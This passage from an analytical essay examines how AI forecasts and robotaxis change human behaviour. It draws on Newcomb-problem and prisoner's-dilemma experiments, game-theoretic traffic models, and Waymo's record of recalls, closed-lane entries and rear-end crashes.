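A forecast can change what it predicts, as with the jam warning in the first section. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studies this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A person takes either both boxes or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has forecast that the person will take only Box B, and nothing if it has forecast that they will take both.

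| | AI forecast "only B" | AI forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes only B** | $3 | $0 |
| **Person takes both** | $4 | $1 |

The contents don't change after the forecast, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more. But someone who believes the AI can foresee their choice may take only Box B, because they then expect to find $3 in it. In two experiments with 801 people in total, the AI didn't analyse anybody, but 41–45% of participants took only Box B when they thought it had made a forecast, compared with 15–26% when a random device had set the contents.

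In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's forecast after each one. The forecast was always "only B" for about half of them and always "both" for the rest. The first group took only Box B about as often at the end as at the start, but in the second group the share who took only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. The AI's apparent accuracy across both groups therefore rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its forecasts never changed.

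Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning could explain much of it. A forecast of "both" left Box B empty, so people who took only that box got nothing and had good reason to switch. About 85% of people also took both boxes with the random device in one of the earlier experiments. The "only B" forecast, which went against that tendency, did not become more accurate.

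On a road, other drivers see how an automated car acts on its forecasts, but not the forecasts themselves. Suppose 70% of drivers at a junction would yield if the car edged forward, but the car forecasts that they will all go. It therefore waits, they all go, and its forecast is right every time. If its designers then retrain it on these encounters, it will learn that drivers there never yield. It could discover this mistake only by edging forward in some encounters, much as Sadigh's car nudges drivers to learn how they react.

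### Fitting current habits or allowing for the agent's effect

An agent can also appear to improve while people learn to exploit it. At the junction from the first section, in a town where everyone yields to the car on the right, an agent might be on the right in, say, half of its encounters. If it follows the rule, it gets 10 in those encounters and 0 in the rest, an average of 5. A more timid agent that always waits gets −5 when it is on the right, because both cars wait, and 0 otherwise, an average of −2.5.

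After some months, drivers learn that the timid agent never goes first, so they stop waiting for it. Its average rises to 0 and the standoffs disappear. Its designers might conclude that it now fits in well, even though following the rule would have earned it 5. If drivers can't tell it from other cars, they may also stop yielding to people who approach from the right and expect to go first.

Waymo's policy at crossings raises the same question. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, the company told Fowler that its car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. This matches what drivers do, and it may prevent some accidents, since a pedestrian who starts crossing in front of a stopped car can walk into the path of one in the next lane. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, argued that Waymo's cars should instead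 stop conspicuously for people on a marked crossing, which might encourage other drivers to do the same.

Koopman's policy takes the agent's own effect into account, but a few cars probably can't change a habit. At London side roads, where only 31% of drivers gave way, pedestrians would still have to wait for most cars even if one car in a thousand always stopped. A large fleet could change a habit, because all its cars can change their behaviour on the same day. An agent that copied London drivers would usually turn without stopping, and a large fleet of such agents would make it harder for the 2022 rule to become normal practice.

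*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 1,152 students in China. Before each round, the students exchanged messages with a new partner, who was either a person or a GPT-4 agent instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents weighed both players' interests but slightly favoured their own.

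When students knew that their partner was a machine, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as people cooperated with each other. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, even though those agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Fair agents sometimes broke a promise, usually to avoid a risky or unequal outcome. Students who played with fair agents also expected other students to cooperate with those agents. Those who played with cooperative agents were divided over whether other students would cooperate in return or exploit the agents.

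This supports a car that gives way when it should and takes its turn when it has one, but not a car that breaks promises. A fair agent that withdraws its cooperation in the game loses a few points, but a car that refused to brake for a pushy pedestrian could kill someone. A car can safely insist on its turn only where it still has time to stop, for example by setting off promptly at a four-way stop.

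Designers of automated cars can't tell from their own cars' encounters alone whether the cars are changing local habits. They could also measure how human drivers treat each other before the cars arrive and at intervals afterwards, and compare the changes with those in similar places without automated cars. If yielding falls only where the cars operate, the cars are a likely cause.

### Roads with equal numbers of human and automated drivers

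The measured effects come from two-player games or from small numbers of automated cars. Predictions about traffic in which half of all cars are automated are still conjecture. In Changing Lanes' *The 50% Problem*, Andrew Miller predicts that disorder will peak when automated vehicles make up 45–55% of traffic, because neither human habits nor coordination between machines will prevail. He expects little trouble below 30% and smoother traffic at 60–70%, but offers no data for these thresholds.

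Salim Furth replies in Market Urbanism that the peak will come much earlier, perhaps at around 5%, because people will learn how automated cars behave. He compares the cars to bicycles, which confuse drivers most where they are rare. He calls his figures "vibes numbers", but has offered to bet Miller a beer that collisions between people and automated vehicles will peak before 25%.

If cars meet at random and a share *s* of them is automated, then 2*s*(1 − *s*) of encounters are between a human driver and an automated car. This is 50% when half of cars are automated, 48% at either 40% or 60%, and 37.5% when a quarter are, so mixed encounters alone don't produce a sharp peak. In Furth's example, 5% of cars are automated and 20% of human drivers haven't yet adjusted, so these drivers meet automated cars in about 1.9% of all encounters. If only 2% of drivers were still confused when half of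 cars were automated, that would fall to 1%. Furth is right if people learn that quickly. But they may learn to exploit automated cars, as the Americans exploited Karpus's AI, and more experience would then make matters worse.

Real traffic is far below these levels. In 2025, Miller estimated that Waymo provided about 0.007% of American car trips. Lorinc reports that by 2026 Waymo had about a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing market, but ride-hailing is only part of the city's traffic.

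Game theory suggests one reason why cautious automated cars might not reduce crashes at a 50% share. In the equilibrium from the first section where everyone acts at random, drivers yield 87% of the time and 1.7% of encounters end in a crash. If agents that always yield replace half of the cars, and drivers can't tell which cars are automated, drivers can go more often until the overall rate of yielding is back at 87%. Human drivers then yield only 74% of the time. Nearly 7% of encounters between two human drivers end in a crash, and the crash rate over all encounters is still 1.7%.

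If human drivers can recognise the agents, they go first whenever they meet one and treat each other as before. The overall crash rate then falls to about 0.4%, but the agents always have to wait for humans. Real drivers wouldn't adjust so exactly, and most have a right-of-way rule to follow. Still, the calculation suggests that making automated cars easy to recognise could make roads safer but the cars easier to exploit.

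## The record of robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis have carried passengers among human drivers for several years, though no city yet has half its cars driving themselves. Their record includes failures that no laboratory had set out to study. It consists mostly of encounters that went wrong, because people rarely film or report a car that crosses a junction without trouble.

### Cars that waited too long

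Google began testing automated cars in 2009, in the project that later became Waymo. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that one of those early cars had failed to get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward.

Many drivers at a four-way stop never quite halt. Suppose three other drivers are each completely still 30% of the time. All three are then still at the same moment less than 3% of the time, so a car that waits for this will hardly ever move. By 2011, Google's engineers had programmed their car to edge forward when the others didn't let it through. Other drivers already knew what the movement meant, because human drivers also creep forward to ask for a turn, as Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin found in their traffic videos.

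A robotaxi also has to understand how other road users respond to it. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed online videos of Waymo's cars and of Teslas running the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. Both systems sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when someone had yielded to them. Failing to go can be dangerous, because the driver who slowed down must decide how long to wait and may give up just as the automated car starts.

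People posted these videos because they found them interesting, and the researchers picked out the moments of trouble, so the study can't show how common such moments were. The software is also several years old. The clips are valuable because they show second by second how an encounter goes wrong.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals, turning many junctions into four-way stops at once. Waymo took its cars off the road, which eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes to the cars' inability to drive without signals. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker of what they had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Such pauses can block a district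 when a large part of a fleet makes them at the same time, although a single car's pause delays only a few people briefly.

### "Confidently assertive"

Excessive caution was also bad for business. In 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". According to an extract published by Human Progress, Ludwick thought this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy, and said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One regular passenger had avoided Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, and had once spent several minutes stuck in one behind a double-parked car. She now thought they drove at least as well as an Uber driver.

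SFist describes a ride that the *San Francisco Chronicle* took with William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the behaviour of Waymo's cars. The cars had started to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian was almost out of the road, as most human drivers do, although it is technically against the rules. David Margines, another product director at Waymo, argued that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what people expect of other drivers.

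Margines's argument fits the New York simulator study, in which drivers hesitated more around a car that crept towards every junction than around one that never yielded. Assertive driving may also discourage the pedestrians and drivers who take advantage of a timid car. But people at the same crossing expect different things from the car. The driver behind may expect it to start promptly, while a pedestrian who drops something and turns back needs it to stay where it is. Researchers could test whether assertive cars are more predictable by measuring how long other road users hesitate around cars before and after they are made more assertive.

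Some later complaints were about cars driving as an impatient person might. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver.

The complaints about school buses were more serious. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars often did stop, but some set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in the arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator to which companies report defects. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles. That is usually considerate, but a car should not move off while children may be crossing.

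Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo cars in November 2026. Most of the violations the agency is examining happened after Waymo updated the software.

We can't tell whether the more assertive driving contributed to any of this. Waymo was expanding, and a larger fleet meets more school buses, so even a fault that predated the change would have shown up more often.

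### Cones and patrol cars

People can suspend the ordinary rules of a road for a few minutes or a night, as when workers close a lane with cones or an officer waves traffic through a red light. Like Sweden's switch to driving on the right, this works because everybody can see that the rule has changed and that others can see it too. A driver who misses the change endangers people who believe the road is closed.

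Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times they drove into one. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars, which mostly meant updating their software because Waymo owns the fleet. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

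The problem came back in the autumn. The later counts below are from recall filing 26E086, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **11 April** | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| **19 April** | 5 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| **18 May** | 7 | Drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
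| **1 October to 6 November** | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| **9 November** | 3 | Entered freeway lanes closed with cones |

Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars entered closed lanes three days later, but this is very weak evidence about whether the update helped. If the cars made mistakes independently, the three entries would suggest that the update made things worse, because at the earlier rate of eight entries in 37 days, the chance of three or more in the next three days would be only about 3%. But the cars run the same software, and at least 15 of the 24 entries in the table happened on three days, probably because cars that met the same closure made the same mistake. If the three entries on 9 November count as one event, the chance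 of at least one such event in three days is nearly 50%, even if the update had no effect.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, came up behind a *traffic break*, in which California Highway Patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them. This one was to let officers clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates. One patrol car then swerves into the gap, and the Waymo moves back into the queue. Rivers adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder, but appears to date the incident to 10 November.

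Human drivers can respond correctly to a traffic break the first time they meet one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Mack Hogan recalls being new to California and confused by a traffic break, but staying behind the officer because one who swerves across the road with lights flashing obviously doesn't want to be overtaken. Hogan had no precedent for the manoeuvre, but could work out what the officer wanted. A planner that detects only slow vehicles with a space beside them would treat the same scene as a chance to overtake. The officers had no contact with Waymo, so they had to stop the robotaxi with their own vehicles.

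California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covered Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called Waymo cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" because people were working there. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country, having previously used them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

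On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. The one for closed lanes covers 4,488 cars, which appears to be the whole fleet. On 30 November, the company was still working on a permanent fix and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

### An officer the car couldn't see

The second recall concerns how Waymo's cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

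When an officer holds up a hand and a lorry then passes between the officer and a waiting driver, the driver knows the instruction still applies. The car's software seems to have treated the signal as lasting only while it was in view. In the school-bus fault, the car also stopped correctly and then moved too soon, although the filing describes the bus as still showing its lights or stop arm.

A car may have trouble learning from training data to remember an officer's signal. In a video, a driver who is waiting at a junction because of a remembered signal looks much the same as one waiting for a gap. The difference shows only when the officer is hidden and the road looks clear, which probably happens rarely in ordinary recordings. A designer who had thought of the case could stage it on a test track in an afternoon. Public roads are useful because they bring up cases that designers haven't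 thought of, and a growing fleet meets more of them. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep meeting situations they have no script for.

### Robotaxis that meet each other

Robotaxis now also get in each other's way, though the evidence is thin. On 3 November 2026, a passenger in Austin, Texas, posted a photograph of what he called a "Robotaxi standoff". *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that he was riding in a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with it, while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab.

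The standoff began with a wrong turn rather than incompatible conventions, but resolving it required coordination. The Cybercab couldn't reverse until the Waymo behind it did, and the Waymo in front could have backed away or waited for the others to make room. Human drivers would probably have settled this by waving or shouting. This account comes entirely from one passenger's posts, which don't show how long the cars were stuck or which moved first.

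*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos queuing behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the traffic lane, and the cars wouldn't cross the double solid line to get past. A single video is also the only evidence for this case.

A human driver might wait too, but 23 in a row would be surprising. If each driver had an independent 10% chance of going round, all 23 would wait only about 9% of the time. If the chance were 50%, all 23 would wait about once in eight million times. The cars' decisions weren't independent, because they had the same software and the same line in front of them. Once the first car decided to wait, the rest were likely to do the same.

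This resembles the AI agents that all chose the same name for their work. Each Waymo's choice is defensible on its own, since the car obeys the road markings and delays its passenger by a few minutes. A test with one car and one van would show the short delay but not the queue. The remedy also has to involve more than one car. For example, the first car could report the blockage so that the others take another street, or a remote worker could approve one way round for all of them.

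### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo's cars have had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, according to company data that Alvarez cites. The 11 closed-lane entries in October and November don't affect this crash rate because none caused a collision or an injury, and the queue of 23 cars doesn't affect it either. The rate is evidence that misunderstandings between Waymo's cars and other road users rarely end in serious injury, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

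The 95% is also a poor measure of how well the cars fit in with human drivers. In a statement about the recalls, quoted by Wilkins, Waymo credits its cars with reducing crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". A car that is never drunk or looking at a phone would avoid many serious crashes even if it had no grasp of local driving habits. An agent could therefore be much safer than people and still be hard for them to predict.

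Lists of incidents have the opposite weakness, because they leave out the encounters that went well, and the recall reports give only the number of failures. If Waymo's cars encountered 1,000 closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, the eleven times they entered one would be a failure rate of 1.1%. If they encountered 100,000, the rate would be 0.011%. To compare this with human drivers, we would also need to know how often people enter closed lanes, but most who do so without hitting anything never appear in any record.

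Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings during the San Francisco power cut suggests that its robotaxis could usually cope with dead traffic signals. Without that figure, video of stalled cars would suggest that they couldn't cope at all. The figure is still incomplete without the number of cars that stalled and how long they blocked the road.

### Struck from behind

The crashes most often blamed on unexpected behaviour are those in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind. The *New York Times* article about Google's early cars opens with an example from August 2015, when a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crossing, the safety driver inside braked, and the car behind hit it.

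In September 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed the 23 most serious crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had been in. In 16 of them, another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo. Surprise is a plausible explanation, since drivers respond later when the car in front does something unusual for the area, such as stopping for a pedestrian on the kerb.

But a share of 70% is not evidence of this by itself. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and another vehicle hits them from behind in 20. A robotaxi that avoids 90% of the other 80 crashes will have eight of them. The table shows the share under three assumptions about how often other drivers hit the robotaxi from behind.

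| Rate of being struck from behind | Such crashes | All crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half the human rate** | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| **Same as the human rate** | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| **Twice the human rate** | 40 | 48 | 83% |

The middle row comes very close to Lee's figure, even though in that row others hit the robotaxi no more often than they would hit a human-driven car. The share is high because the robotaxi has so few crashes of other kinds. A high share is therefore no reason to think that robotaxis are hit more often than human-driven cars, but the numbers are invented, so they don't show that the true rates are the same.

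A better comparison would use the rate of such crashes per million miles for robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets at the same times of day. It would also need to account for how often each stops, because a taxi that often pulls over for passengers gives other drivers more chances to hit it. If robotaxis still had a higher rate, the comparison would not explain why. They might brake harder than people do, or other drivers might watch them instead of the road.

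To test for surprise directly, researchers could compare different stops by the same fleet. They would take every crash in which another vehicle hit a braking robotaxi, and a random sample of occasions when a robotaxi braked equally hard with a car equally close behind and nothing happened. They would then ask people who didn't know the outcome to judge from video whether a local driver would have stopped there. Suppose they judged 40% of the stops that ended in a crash to be unexpected, but only 10% of the others. The odds of a crash would be

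(40/60) / (10/90) = 6

times as high for an unexpected stop as for an ordinary one. If the two percentages were the same, surprise would be an unlikely explanation.

Waymo's cars record video and braking continuously, so the company could run this comparison now. It could also check whether other drivers ran into its cars less often after it made the cars more assertive in 2025. That would be a weaker test, because Waymo's cars also moved into new cities and onto freeways, where traffic behind them behaves differently.
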